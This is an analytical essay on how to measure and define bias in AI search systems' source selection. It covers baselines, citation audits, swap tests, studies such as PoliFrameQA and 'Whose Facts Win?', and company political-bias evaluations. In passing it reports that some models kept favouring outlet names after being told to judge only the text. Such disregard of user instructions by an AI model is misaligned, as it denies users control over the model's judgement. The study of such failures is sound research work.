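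Even without the 50% to 55% range, the audit shows a difference between models. Of their confirmed references, 91.8% of GPT-5-mini's and 77.3% of Claude Haiku 4.5's were open access. Whether 91.8% is too high depends partly on the user. A student without access to a university library might want every reference to be free, while a researcher writing a systematic review needs the relevant papers whatever they cost. The audit is weak evidence about AI search systems, which can look for papers instead of recalling them.

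### Grokipedia, Wikipedia and four judges

An auditor can also ask AI models to judge whether a source is neutral. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) did this for Wikipedia and Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that xAI's Grok model writes. The study covered 1,394 politicians who had served in government and had an article in both. Four models rated each article on a five-point scale from "strongly biased against" the politician to "strongly biased in favor". The table shows the percentage of articles each model rated neutral.

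| Judge | Grokipedia | Wikipedia | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.2% | 34.7% | 19.5 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 79.2% | 86.7% | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84.2% | 89.7% | 5.5 |
| Grok 4 | 65.6% | 70.0% | 4.4 |

All four models rated Wikipedia as neutral more often than the encyclopedia that Grok wrote, including Grok itself, which might have favoured its own work. But the gap was more than four times as large when Claude judged as when Grok did. Claude called only a third of Wikipedia's articles neutral, compared with nearly nine in ten for DeepSeek. An auditor who used a single model could have reported that Wikipedia was mostly neutral or mostly biased, depending on the model.

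The instructions to the judges included a definition of neutrality that closely followed Wikipedia's policy, which could have given Wikipedia an advantage. To check this, the researchers removed the definition and repeated the ratings for 100 pairs of articles. About 86% of the ratings stayed exactly the same, so the wording of the instructions probably had little effect. However, language models are usually trained on Wikipedia, and the check can't rule out that this training may have led them to rate its style as neutral. The researchers also didn't compare the models' ratings with those of human readers.

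For somebody who rejects Wikipedia's idea of neutrality, the more useful result is how the articles varied with the politicians' views, as measured by experts' ratings of their parties. Grokipedia's articles were more favourable to politicians from economically right-wing parties and less favourable to those from parties that support equality for gay and transgender people. Wikipedia's articles were slightly more favourable to politicians from parties that support such equality, and economic views had no clear effect.

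Calling either pattern a bias assumes that politicians of every ideology deserve equally favourable articles, which might not be true. If one party's ministers had more criminal convictions, an accurate encyclopedia would describe them less favourably. But Grokipedia and Wikipedia were describing the same people, so if the judges are right that Grokipedia treats right-wing politicians more favourably than Wikipedia does, at least one of the two must be more or less favourable than the facts warrant.

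## Can inherited bias be defined without a contested baseline?

If an audit found that an AI system cited mostly left-leaning outlets, the company could reply that the bias was inherited, because its search engine had returned mostly left-leaning outlets. Researchers can check part of this defence by comparing the pages the model received with the pages it cited. The comparison shows where a lean came from, but whether the lean is a bias depends on what the sources should have been.

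### Input, ranking and output

Kulshrestha, Eslami and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying Search Bias*, separated the stages for Twitter's search engine. A query first selects a set of relevant tweets, and a ranking system then puts them in order. If each tweet has a leaning score *s* and *n* tweets are relevant, the input bias is their average:

IB = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

This is the lean that someone would see, on average, in relevant tweets drawn at random. For the ranked list, let B(i) be the average score of the top *i* results. The output bias of the first *r* results is the average of these averages, which gives the top result the most weight:

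OB = (B(1) + B(2) + … + B(r)) / r

The ranking bias is the difference between them:

RB = OB − IB

Suppose three relevant tweets score 1, 0 and −1, so the input bias is 0. If the engine ranks them in that order, the top one, two and three results average 1, 0.5 and 0, and the output bias is the mean of those averages, 0.5. The ranking bias is therefore 0.5, even though the list contains every relevant tweet.

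The researchers applied these formulas to a week in December 2015 that included a presidential primary debate for each party. Every ten minutes they saved the top 20 results for 25 searches, and they collected more than 8.2 million tweets containing the search terms. They scored each tweet from −1 (Republican) to 1 (Democratic) by its author's politics, which they inferred from the accounts the author followed. The table shows some of the averages for the week.

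| Search | Input bias | Output bias | Ranking bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernie Sanders | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.16 |
| Hillary Clinton | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Donald Trump | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| Jeb Bush | 0.09 | −0.31 | −0.40 |
| republican debate | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| rep debate | 0.40 | 0.31 | −0.09 |

Most of the lean in the results for Sanders was already in the tweets about him. For the 14 Republican candidates, the average lean went from 0.07 in the input to −0.11 in the output, so the ranking turned a slight Democratic lean into a slight Republican one. Popularity explains much of this. When the researchers reordered the results by number of retweets, Bush's ranking bias was −0.46, close to the −0.40 from Twitter's own ranking. So part of the bias that the formula attributes to the ranking system came from users' retweets.

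A positive input score may partly reflect neutral tweets by Democrats. In *Search bias quantification* (2018), a longer version of the study, 55% of the tweets that crowd workers judged neutral came from users whom the method had classified as Democratic. The input measure was also incomplete, because the researchers' collection contained only 74.8% of the tweets that appeared in the search results.

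Even if the scores were perfectly accurate, the verdict on a ranking would depend on what they were compared with. Twitter's ranking moved the results for both Clinton and Trump towards the Democrats. Kulshrestha and colleagues looked at how many of the tweets about each candidate came from political opponents, so they wrote that the ranking "mitigated" the problem for Clinton and "enhanced" it for Trump. If the standard is a score of zero, the ranking made both lists worse by moving them further from zero. If the standard is Twitter as a whole, where a random sample of all tweets that month scored 0.3, the ranking improved both lists. Relative to that sample, Clinton's results went from −0.27 to −0.09 and Trump's from −0.11 to −0.01.

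### From search results to citations

AI search adds at least one more step, in which the model chooses which results to cite. The sources may also appear in a different order from the search engine's, as *Web search in Latin America* (2026) explains.

Let *I* be the percentage of relevant indexed pages that support a view, *R* the percentage of the results the model receives, *C* the percentage of the pages it cites, and *b* the baseline. Then

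C − b = (I − b) + (R − I) + (C − R)

The left side is the source skew of the citations. On the right, the baseline *b* appears only in the first bracket, so the ranking's contribution, R − I, and the model's contribution, C − R, do not depend on it.

These percentages count every page equally, whereas the output bias for Twitter gives more weight to the top results, so mixing the two methods would cause errors. If a model cited all three tweets in the three-tweet example, its citations would average 0. Compared with the output bias of 0.5, the model would seem to have added a lean of −0.5, even though it had passed on everything it received.

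An auditor also needs to know which results the model received. Google's public results may be a poor substitute, because Zhang and colleagues found that many of the sites in AI answers were missing from the first page of an ordinary search.

### One chain, four baselines

Suppose someone asks an AI whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment. View A is that it does. In this invented example, 60% of the relevant indexed pages support view A, as do 70% of the search results and 80% of the AI's citations. The ranking and the model each add 10 percentage points. The table shows the skew at each stage against four baselines.

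| Baseline | Index (60%) | Search results (70%) | Citations (80%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split between two views (50%) | +10 | +20 | +30 |
| Experts, 90% of whom hold view A | −30 | −20 | −10 |
| Informed user who wants 75% | −15 | −5 | +5 |
| The index itself (60%) | 0 | +10 | +20 |

The model inherits an excess of 20 points if the baseline is an equal split, and it makes that excess worse. With the experts as the baseline, it inherits a shortfall of 20 points and corrects half of it. With the informed user as the baseline, it turns a small inherited shortfall into a small excess. With the index as the baseline, it inherits nothing from the index, by definition, but it still inherits the ranking's 10 points. A company that used the search results as its baseline could say that its model inherited nothing.

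The inherited share of the shortfall also depends on the baseline. It is two-thirds when measured against an equal split (20 of 30 points) and half when measured against the index (10 of 20). Against the experts, the inherited shortfall is twice as large as the final one, so it makes no sense to call it a share of the total. A claim such as "most of the bias comes from the search engine" is therefore incomplete without a stated baseline.

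The example suggests that an auditor can measure transmission without a norm, but needs one to call what the system transmits "bias". The second claim follows from Kelly's account of bias as a departure from a genuine norm. Someone who rejects that account could object that experiments can identify inherited bias directly, that some cases are too clear to need a baseline, or that the arithmetic depends on a convenient choice of measure.

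### Swapping the search results

A researcher could ask a model the same question about the minimum wage twice, each time with results from a different search engine. Suppose view A makes up 70% of engine X's results and 50% of engine Y's, and the model then gives it 80% and 62% of its citations. The results differ by 20 points and the citations by 18, so the model has carried 90% of the difference into its citations. This is a causal finding, and the researcher doesn't need an opinion about the minimum wage to reach it.

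If inherited bias is defined as whatever disappears when the researcher replaces the search engine, the amount depends on the replacement. Replacing X with Y would remove 18 points. If the replacement were an engine Z that returned exactly the same pages as X, nothing would disappear, and X would count as having passed on no bias. The replacement engine is acting as the baseline, and someone who trusts the experts could say that Y is more biased than X.

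*Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (2025) reports a similar test in which several models were given collections of documents that either reflected gender stereotypes or contradicted them. Every model's answers became more stereotyped with the stereotypical collection and less stereotyped with the other. This is strong evidence that bias passes from documents to answers. Few people would dispute that the stereotypical collection was the biased one, because they already share a norm against stereotyping.

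Evidence about commercial search engines is less direct. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) put 11,200 questions from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange to ten models, two from each of five companies, and checked whether each cited source was of a suitable type for the subject. A personal blog might be suitable for a cooking question but not for a medical one. About 8% of GPT-5's citations failed this test, compared with 30% of Claude Haiku's. The company that made the model accounted for 96% of the variation in suitability between models, far more than the 44% or so that random pairs of the models would account for on average.

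Seo and colleagues suggest that the search infrastructure is responsible, which is plausible because larger models and models that reasoned for longer usually cited much the same types of source as other models from the same company. But models from one company probably also share training methods and instructions. To separate these causes, researchers would have to give one company's model the search results of another. Even then, the 96% would describe only what caused the differences. The judgement that 8% is better than 30% comes from panels of specialists, who rated how suitable each type of source was for each subject.

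Experiments can also isolate what the model adds. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) describes tests in which researchers hide the web addresses and source names in a list of results, restore them, and then swap them between sources the model prefers and sources it avoids. If the model's choice follows the name while the text stays the same, the name caused the choice. This effect is not necessarily a bias, because a publisher's name can be good evidence of an article's reliability.

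### Cases that every baseline condemns

People can sometimes agree that search results are skewed without agreeing on a baseline. In the minimum wage example, the four baselines range from 50% to 90%. If 95% of the search results supported view A, that would exceed all four baselines, by 5 to 45 points. The actual share, 70%, falls within the range, so people can still dispute whether it is too high or too low.

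Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, found a case where different baselines agree. Before the European Parliament election of June 2024, they used automated browsers in five countries to run neutral searches such as "european parliament parties". They counted how often each political family appeared in the headlines and web addresses of the results. On Google, the radical right's share of these mentions was 30 points higher than its share in the polls, 32 points higher than its share of the 2019 results and 17 points higher than its share of media coverage. It was also higher than an equal share. An AI that took its sources from these results would probably inherit an excess of radical-right mentions by all four baselines.

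ChatGPT, answering without web access, also mentioned the radical right more often than the polls or past results would justify. But these mentions didn't exceed the radical right's share of media coverage, which was already high. Whether ChatGPT mentioned it too often therefore depends on whether one thinks answers should reflect the news or votes.

Even the result for Google has possible explanations that none of the four baselines covers. Damião and colleagues counted mentions whether they were favourable or not, so a list of articles warning about the radical right would score the same as a list praising it. A voter might also reasonably want to read more about parties whose support is changing quickly, in which case the appropriate share of mentions for those parties could be higher than any of the four baselines. Agreement among baselines makes a charge of bias more convincing, but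 only if the baselines include the standards that reasonable people would use.

Some biases seem clear before anyone has proposed a baseline. Google's top result for "did the Holocaust happen?" was once a neo-Nazi page, and most people would say that an AI that cited it as evidence had inherited a bias. The page might not have counted as biased when compared with the index, since deniers may have written many of the pages that matched those words. Most people would then reject the index as a baseline for that question rather than accept the page. We can therefore recognise some biases without a complete standard, and use them to test proposed standards. We are still relying on a norm, in this case that sources on a factual question shouldn't mislead people about well-documented history.

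Some norms, like the rule in the Google Shopping case, don't set a target for the mix of sources. If a search engine secretly promoted pages for money, an AI that relied on its ranking would inherit a bias, even if nobody could say what percentage of the results should support view A. This kind of inherited bias is probably the most useful to look for, because people who disagree about the minimum wage can still agree on the rule against it.

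### When the steps don't add up

Percentages are convenient because the contributions of the stages add up to the total. Other measures lack this property. *BiasBusters* (2025) studies how language models choose between interchangeable online tools and measures bias as the total variation distance from an equal split. For shares *p* and a baseline *b*, the distance is

D = ½ Σ |pᵢ − bᵢ|

An equal split makes sense for tools that do the same job equally well, since a model has no good reason to prefer one over another. But an equal split among web pages would treat a careless article and a careful study as interchangeable.

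The distance also ignores direction. For the informed user who wants 75%, the distances at the three stages are 15, 5 and 5 points. The model appears to have contributed nothing, although it raised view A's share by 10 points, from 5 points below the target to 5 above. The distance can therefore show whether the model made the list worse for this user, but not whether it changed the list.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of how far one distribution is from another, causes a different problem:

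KL(p, q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

In the example, the search results diverge from the index by 0.022, and the citations diverge from the search results by 0.026. These add up to less than 0.05, but the citations diverge from the index by 0.092. Without making an arithmetical mistake, an auditor could attribute 28% of the total divergence to the model by dividing the model's own step by the total, or 76% by subtracting the ranking's step from the total and attributing the rest to the model.

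This objection shows that "how much did the model add?" can have several answers even when nobody disputes the norms. It doesn't show that measuring each step requires a norm, because an auditor can report all three percentages and let readers compare them.

A more serious difficulty arises when a model responds only partly to what it reads. *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) predicts the political lean of an answer from the documents the model receives. In simplified notation, the lean is

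y = a + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

where each *x* is the lean of the document at one position in the list, each *w* is the influence of that position, and *a* is a constant that represents the model's own tendency. This looks like a clean division between inherited and added lean. The study found that both the influences and the constant varied between models.

But the constant can depend on where the scale puts its centre. Suppose *a* is 0.1 and the influences add up to 0.6. If every document scores 0.25, the answer scores 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.25. Someone who thinks the true political centre is at 0.25 would say that centrist documents produced a centrist answer, so the model has no lean of its own. But on the original scale, documents at 0 produce an answer at 0.1, so the model seems to have a lean. Moving the centre doesn't change the influences, but it does change *a* unless the influences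 add up to 1.

An auditor can measure how strongly a model's output responds to its input without choosing a centre, but may need one to separate the documents' lean from the model's own.

### Who decides which pages are relevant?

All of these measurements begin with a set of relevant pages. For Twitter, Kulshrestha and colleagues counted a tweet as relevant if it contained the search terms. By this rule, the input bias was 0.27 for "republican debate", 0.40 for "rep debate" and 0.10 for the hashtag #gopdebate, although all three refer to the same event. Someone measuring the lean of tweets about the debate could choose any of these sets or combine them. Using the #gopdebate tweets as the input for the "republican debate" results would raise the ranking bias from 0.26 to 0.43.

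The choice is harder for web pages, because a page can be about the minimum wage without using those words. An auditor who includes only academic studies will find a different share of sources for view A than one who includes newspaper columns, and choosing between them is already part of the dispute over what makes a good selection. The researchers also acknowledge that many search systems rank pages directly without first forming a relevant set, which makes it hard to separate the input from the ranking.

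In AI search, the model helps decide what is relevant because it writes the queries. Suppose a search for "minimum wage employment effects" would return results that are 60% for view A, but the model searches for "minimum wage job losses" and gets 70%. The extra 10 percentage points look inherited because they are in the results before the model chooses any citations, but the model's query caused them. An auditor who wants to assign responsibility should measure the query's effect separately.

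The stages can also form a loop. Amani and colleagues found that models take some of the words for later queries from earlier results. In everyday use, Claude sent one query at a time, while ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek could send several at once. If the first results mostly report job losses, the next query may ask about them, so the lean of the first ranking will influence what counts as relevant in the second.

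### PoliFrameQA and the survival of slanted facts

A model can cite one article from each side and still take most of its facts from one of them. *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?* (Lai, Zou and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called PoliFrameQA to examine this. Each of its 1,907 questions about American politics comes with one article from the left, one from the centre and one from the right, and any one of the three is enough to answer it.

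For each article, GPT-4o-mini wrote an answer using that article alone, and another model divided the answer into individual facts. An automated system then marked the facts that appeared in only one side's answer and might sway readers through selective emphasis or framing. These slanted facts could be true. The researchers then gave all three articles to each of five models. The table shows the percentage of each side's slanted facts that appeared in the combined answers. It leaves out GPT-4o-mini, which had written the single-article answers.

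| Model | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 55.2% | 56.5% | 59.6% |
| Qwen2 7B | 60.2% | 60.3% | 61.2% |
| TxGemma 9B | 48.7% | 48.5% | 51.2% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 56.5% | 52.4% | 54.2% |

All four models reproduced a larger share of the right's slanted facts than of the centre's, and according to the abstract, such systems "selectively amplify bias from certain political leanings". The evidence for this is weak. The gaps between right and centre were only 0.9 to 3.1 points, and the 95% interval for every model included zero. When the researchers generated new answers to 100 of the questions, the gap for Qwen2 changed sign between runs, and the gap for DeepSeek, originally positive, was negative in both new runs. Several newer models reproduced more of the centre's slanted facts than of the right's.

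The finding that slanted facts get through is much more secure, since about half or more of them survived in every row of the table. Whether the models amplified the slant depends on how facts in the reference answers are counted. Slanted facts made up between 7.6% and 10.9% of the facts in these models' answers. If a fact that several sides reported counts once for each side, slanted facts made up about 7% of the facts in the reference answers, so the models amplified the slant. If it counts only once, they made up roughly 11% to 13%, so the models mostly diluted it.

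The measures can also give conflicting results about whether a remedy works. In a test with 500 questions, an instruction to be neutral reduced the slanted share of the facts in Llama 2's answers from 7.9% to 6.7%. But the share of the articles' slanted facts that appeared in the answers rose for all three sides, by 0.7 to 7.7 percentage points. These increases could be due to chance, since each side's figures have a margin of error of 5 or 6 points.

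PoliFrameQA has built-in baselines. Its articles are split equally between left, centre and right. It also measures each fact's slant against the other two articles, so it can't detect a slant that all three share. The system marks a fact as slanted if it estimates that at least 30% of human judges would do so. Lowering this cut-off to 25% would increase the number of facts marked as slanted by about a third.

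Lai and colleagues don't classify any model as biased or unbiased, and say their measures show only relative differences in what an answer reproduces. To classify a model, they would have to decide how many slanted facts a good answer should contain, and the right number may not be zero. For example, every human judge marked the statement "Rod Blagojevich undermined democracy" as slanted. Blagojevich, a former governor of Illinois, went to prison for crimes that included trying to sell a seat in the US Senate. An answer about his career that left out any such judgement might be less slanted by this test, but some readers would think it was too kind to him.

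## Can source choice be tested when people disagree about the baseline?

Someone who wants sources to match expert opinion and someone who wants an equal split can still agree that an AI should treat like cases alike. Researchers can test this without deciding what mix of sources is right. In a swap test, they keep a text fixed, change the outlet named as its source, and check whether the model's choice changes. Models may also favour whichever result comes first, so *Source Preference in the Wild* uses four versions of each pair of search results, covering both ways of assigning the two source names and both orders of the results.

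### The same story under another name

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models from six companies, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1-Mini and Microsoft's Phi-4. The researchers used ChatGPT to write 25 pairs of short news articles, each pair on the same topic, and attached the names of 60 outlets, 20 each from the left, centre and right. Each model played a news editor and chose which article to publish "based on journalistic standards". The study paired every outlet with every other equally often, so a model unaffected by the names would have picked each outlet about 50% of the time.

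The larger models clearly preferred some outlets to others, and models with strong preferences tended to prefer the same ones. Left-leaning and centrist outlets generally ranked above right-leaning ones. The smallest models barely distinguished between outlets.

Some preferences made sense. In a similar test with research papers, the models chose papers labelled as from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the subject was medicine, but only 19% when it was computer vision.

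Khan and colleagues then used real articles about 3,855 news events, with one each from the left, centre and right for every event. Showing the outlets' names moved the choices of most of the larger models towards the left and centre. When the researchers put left-leaning or centrist names on right-leaning articles, the models readily chose those articles. But the models' choices were already skewed against right-leaning articles when they saw only the text, and the names added to that skew. The experiment can't show whether the text-only skew came from the models' politics or from differences in the quality of the articles.

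In another version, the researchers told the models to disregard their preconceptions about outlets and judge only the article. The instruction made little difference and sometimes increased the preference for the left and centre. The cause is unclear. Fox News often appears near the phrase "journalistic standards" in training data but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC ranked high despite appearing near it less often.

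### Which source wins a factual dispute?

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, used no real outlets in their test. They created 7,440 pairs of conflicting descriptions of 373 fictional people, places, organisations and other entities, giving, for example, two birth dates for the same person. They attributed the descriptions to invented government agencies, newspapers, social media users and private individuals, and asked 13 openly available models which version was correct. Neither version was more plausible than the other, and the models could not have learned the answer in training.

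They measured a source preference as the change in the probability of an answer when the sources are named:

SP = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named)

For example, a model might give answer A a probability of 50% without sources, and 60% when a government agency supports A and a social media user supports B. Its preference for the agency is then 10 percentage points.

Eleven of the 13 models favoured both kinds of institution over both kinds of individual. The combined ranking put government first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users last. All the models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and social media users with more followers. For Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models, the government's advantage over a social media user was only 3.4 points.

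Repetition had a much larger effect. Schuster and colleagues gave a social media user's claim extra support in three ways and measured how far the average preference moved from its original value.

| Support for the social media claim | Average change (points) |
|---|---|
| The same user's description appears twice | 30.0 |
| Two users each supply an identical description | 33.9 |
| Two users' names appear above a single description | 6.2 |

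In the first two cases, all 13 models switched to the social media claim. In the third, they generally stayed with the government. The models therefore responded mainly to seeing the text twice and much less to the number of people who supported it. An AI with this weakness could be misled by an article that 50 websites have republished, even if it knew that all the copies came from the same source.

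Telling the models to ignore repetition helped but was usually not enough. Retraining Gemma 3 4B and instructing it to consider credibility worked better. In a test that set government sources against repeated claims with no source, this reduced the effect of repetition by 79% and kept 72.5% of the original preference for government sources.

The models also rarely indicated that they lacked the information to answer. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered" and named no sources, eight of the 13 gave it a probability below 10%.

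These results may not apply to current AI search systems. Both studies mostly used small models that were old by late 2026. Schuster and colleagues presented the facts in tables and didn't let the models reason before answering.

### Is an outlet's name irrelevant?

Calling a choice biased because it followed the name assumes the name should not have mattered. Khan and colleagues take no position on this, and Schuster and colleagues say no ranking of sources is perfect for every context.

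A name can be good evidence. Suppose one newspaper's reports are correct 90% of the time and another's 70%, and their errors are independent. If they contradict each other and exactly one is right, the probability that it is the first newspaper is

(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) ≈ 0.79

If an AI can cite only one of two newspaper reports, and knows only that one newspaper is more reliable, it should choose that newspaper's report every time. In a swap test, it would follow the more reliable newspaper's name in every trial, which would look like extreme favouritism. The researchers would also have misled it by putting that name on the other newspaper's report.

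But somebody has to supply the 90% and 70% figures, and if they come from fact-checkers, a critic who distrusts fact-checkers will reject them. If the two newspapers are in fact equally accurate, the same behaviour favours one of them for no good reason. The dispute over baselines then becomes a dispute over which outlets are reliable. A fixed ranking of types of source wouldn't resolve it either. An AI that always put government sources first would follow the CDC's page on vaccines and autism over the medical societies that rejected it.

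Other swaps avoid this problem because the change carries no information about reliability. Repeating the same person's statement, for example, doesn't make a claim more likely to be true. Khan and colleagues also found that models could judge an outlet differently when its label gave its founding year instead of its age, although these are the same fact. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when the label was the outlet's name, but in 51% when it was the outlet's address on X. The model probably didn't recognise the address, so this is better evidence of ignorance than of partiality, but the outlet would lose citations either way.

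A user can also make the name irrelevant by asking the model to judge only the text. Khan and colleagues told models not to follow the names, and those that still did disobeyed their instructions, whatever the right baseline is.

These tests catch only some faults. A model that cited the same newspaper for every question, regardless of how the researchers labelled it or ordered the results, would pass the repetition and labelling tests. To judge the model's overall choice of sources, people need either an agreed baseline or a procedure they can accept without one.

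### Procedures for people who disagree

An auditor could report the skew against several baselines. In the earlier minimum wage example, the same citations overrepresented view A by 30 points against one baseline and underrepresented it by 10 points against another. Publishing all the figures lets readers apply their own standard and prevents an auditor from reporting only the most damaging figure.

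The result still depends on who chooses the baselines. In that example, a list with 95% of its sources for view A exceeds all four baselines, but it would fall within the range if someone added a fifth baseline of 97%. Requiring an AI to match every baseline would be no better, since no list can match both 50% and 90%. Auditors should therefore choose the baselines before they see the results. Even then, the report does little to help an AI company decide which sources to cite when the baselines conflict.

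A company could instead choose the baseline by type of question. It might use expert consensus for factual questions, proportional representation for questions of value, and the user's preferences for restaurant recommendations. This matches how people judge sources, and most objections to each baseline come from cases it doesn't suit.

Deciding which type a question belongs to is difficult. A company could treat a factual question as settled when at least 90% of surveyed specialists agree. By that rule, the carbon tax statement that 93% of the Chicago economists accepted would count as settled, but the taxi statement that 86% accepted would not. With a cut-off of 80%, both would. People whose view most specialists reject have a reason to call the question open, as the CDC's new page does for vaccines and autism. But a published cut-off at least prevents a company from calling questions settled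 only when it likes the answer.

Measuring approval among people with opposed views avoids the need to classify the questions. Suppose 85% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans accept one list of sources, while 56% and 54% accept another. The first list has higher average approval, but the second is better if the aim is to raise approval on the less satisfied side. Stray and colleagues found that text giving each side a paragraph could win similar approval from both. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, a study by the political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors found that users overwhelmingly saw some of the most popular models as leaning left. It also found that a small change to the instructions made many models more neutral and more widely trusted.

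Both studies asked people about the answers, not the sources. People may also reject a list because it contains accurate reports they dislike. People's approval seems most useful for questions of value, and it would be a poor way to decide whether to cite a claimed refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

The AI could also show users its rule for choosing sources and let them change it. Khan and colleagues recommend this kind of control, but their results suggest that some settings would work better than others. When GPT-4.1-Nano chose between Amazon sellers, it picked the cheapest in 48.4% of cases, and in 70% when told to prioritise price. Telling models to ignore news outlets' reputations had little effect. A setting such as "prefer large studies" may therefore be more reliable than "don't favour famous newspapers", and a company should run swap tests to check that each setting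 works as described. Many users will never open the settings, so the company still needs a default.

People could also choose between AI systems with different rules. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher 2025) includes this kind of diversity among eight ways to approximate neutrality, along with presenting several reasonable views and being open about how a system works. But if models from different companies prefer the same outlets, as Khan and colleagues found, switching may not change the sources much.

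### The US order on "woke AI"

President Trump's July 2025 order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025) limits which language models federal agencies may buy and sets out two principles. Under "truth-seeking", models must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", they must not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

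In December 2025, the White House budget office (OMB) issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, guidance that repeats the two principles but drops the words "such as DEI". Agencies must write the principles into new contracts and obtain basic documents from sellers, such as a usage policy and a summary of the model's training and risks. They may also ask for the results of bias tests or features that make a model cite its sources. Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles* lists the guidance as in force from March 2026. It lapses in December 2027 unless OMB's director decides otherwise.

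The truth-seeking principle is closest to the expert-consensus baseline, but neither document specifies whose judgement counts when experts and officials disagree. If an AI rejected the CDC's page on vaccines, both the AI and the CDC could claim to be following scientific inquiry. The neutrality principle sets no target for the mix of viewpoints. Its most specific rule concerns what developers intend and disclose, so it may not cover an unintended preference for left-leaning outlets that a model picked up in training.

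The guidance adapts the standard to the type of use. For example, OMB notes that truth-seeking will probably matter more than ideological neutrality for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents. But both documents are mainly about what a model writes. Displaying sources would help an agency inspect them, but the guidance includes no test of whether the selection is fair.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic measure

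OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, with wording that ranges from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. A model grades each answer from 0 to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, expressing political opinions as the model's own, covering one side too heavily, and refusing to answer without good reason.

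Of the four models tested, the older o3 had the highest average score, 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in ordinary use showed signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so this share of all answers is weak evidence of how ChatGPT handles political questions.

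OpenAI's test for political bias penalises answers that omit one of several "legitimate" viewpoints, which is the closest it comes to a baseline for sources. This resembles a requirement to cover every reasonable view, though OpenAI decides which views are legitimate. But OpenAI explicitly excluded web search, including source selection, from the test. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated in October, still presents this test as the company's way of checking for political bias.

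For some election questions, OpenAI avoids the problem by choosing the source in advance. ChatGPT gets live vote counts from the Associated Press and, in the United States, voting information from the non-profit Democracy Works. This is sensible for a question such as where to vote, on which few people would want several viewpoints, but it wouldn't work for the question of which candidate has the better economic policy.

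Anthropic's test is closer to a swap test. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, with each pair making the same kind of request from opposing political perspectives. A model scores badly if it engages better with one side than the other, for example by writing three careful paragraphs for one and a few bullet points for the other. The table shows each model's even-handedness score.

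| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

The even-handedness test uses equal treatment of two sides as its baseline. This suits requests for persuasive essays, which made up part of the test, but it suits questions about evidence less well. The grader looks for similar "strength of evidence" in both answers, yet if one position has much better evidence, an accurate model should give answers of unequal strength. Anthropic also wants Claude to be accurate and to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, but the score doesn't show how a model should weigh these aims against equal treatment.

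Anthropic has kept using the measure. *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) reports scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 again includes a section on political even-handedness. In the April update, Anthropic also tested whether Claude searched the web when asked about the US midterm elections. Opus 4.7 did so for 92% of the questions and Sonnet 4.6 for 95%. Anthropic reasonably presents this as evidence that users get current information, but a model could search every time and still take all its sources from one side.

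Auditors could also use paired requests to test how an AI search system chooses sources. They could ask it for the best evidence that a higher minimum wage reduces employment, then for the best evidence that it doesn't, and compare the two lists. If good reviews existed on both sides, but one list contained recent reviews and the other only opinion columns, the system would fail the test. Auditors could reach that result without agreeing on what mix of viewpoints a neutral answer should contain.

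### Who designs the procedure?

A sceptic could say that all of this only moves the dispute from which sources are right to who chose the baselines, wrote the test questions or picked the judges. The company tests give this objection some support. OpenAI wrote the reference answers it used to check its grader, GPT-5, which was also one of the models it was testing. Anthropic's main grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also in its own test. Hickok (2026) criticises the federal guidance for letting sellers evaluate themselves.

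When Anthropic checked its results with other graders, GPT-5 agreed with Sonnet 4.5 on even-handedness for 92% of the pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with one another 85% of the time. The scores therefore don't depend much on which of these models does the grading, but the models could still be wrong, since they may share the same political assumptions. Anthropic has published its questions and grading instructions, so a critic can replace either and run the test again.

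People often find it easier to agree on a procedure than on a result. Political parties, for example, accept the same rules for counting votes although each wants a different winner. A procedure applies to many future cases, and people who don't know which cases will go against them have a reason to choose a fair one. A critic of AI search might therefore accept a rule for choosing baselines before an audit but reject the same rule after seeing the results.

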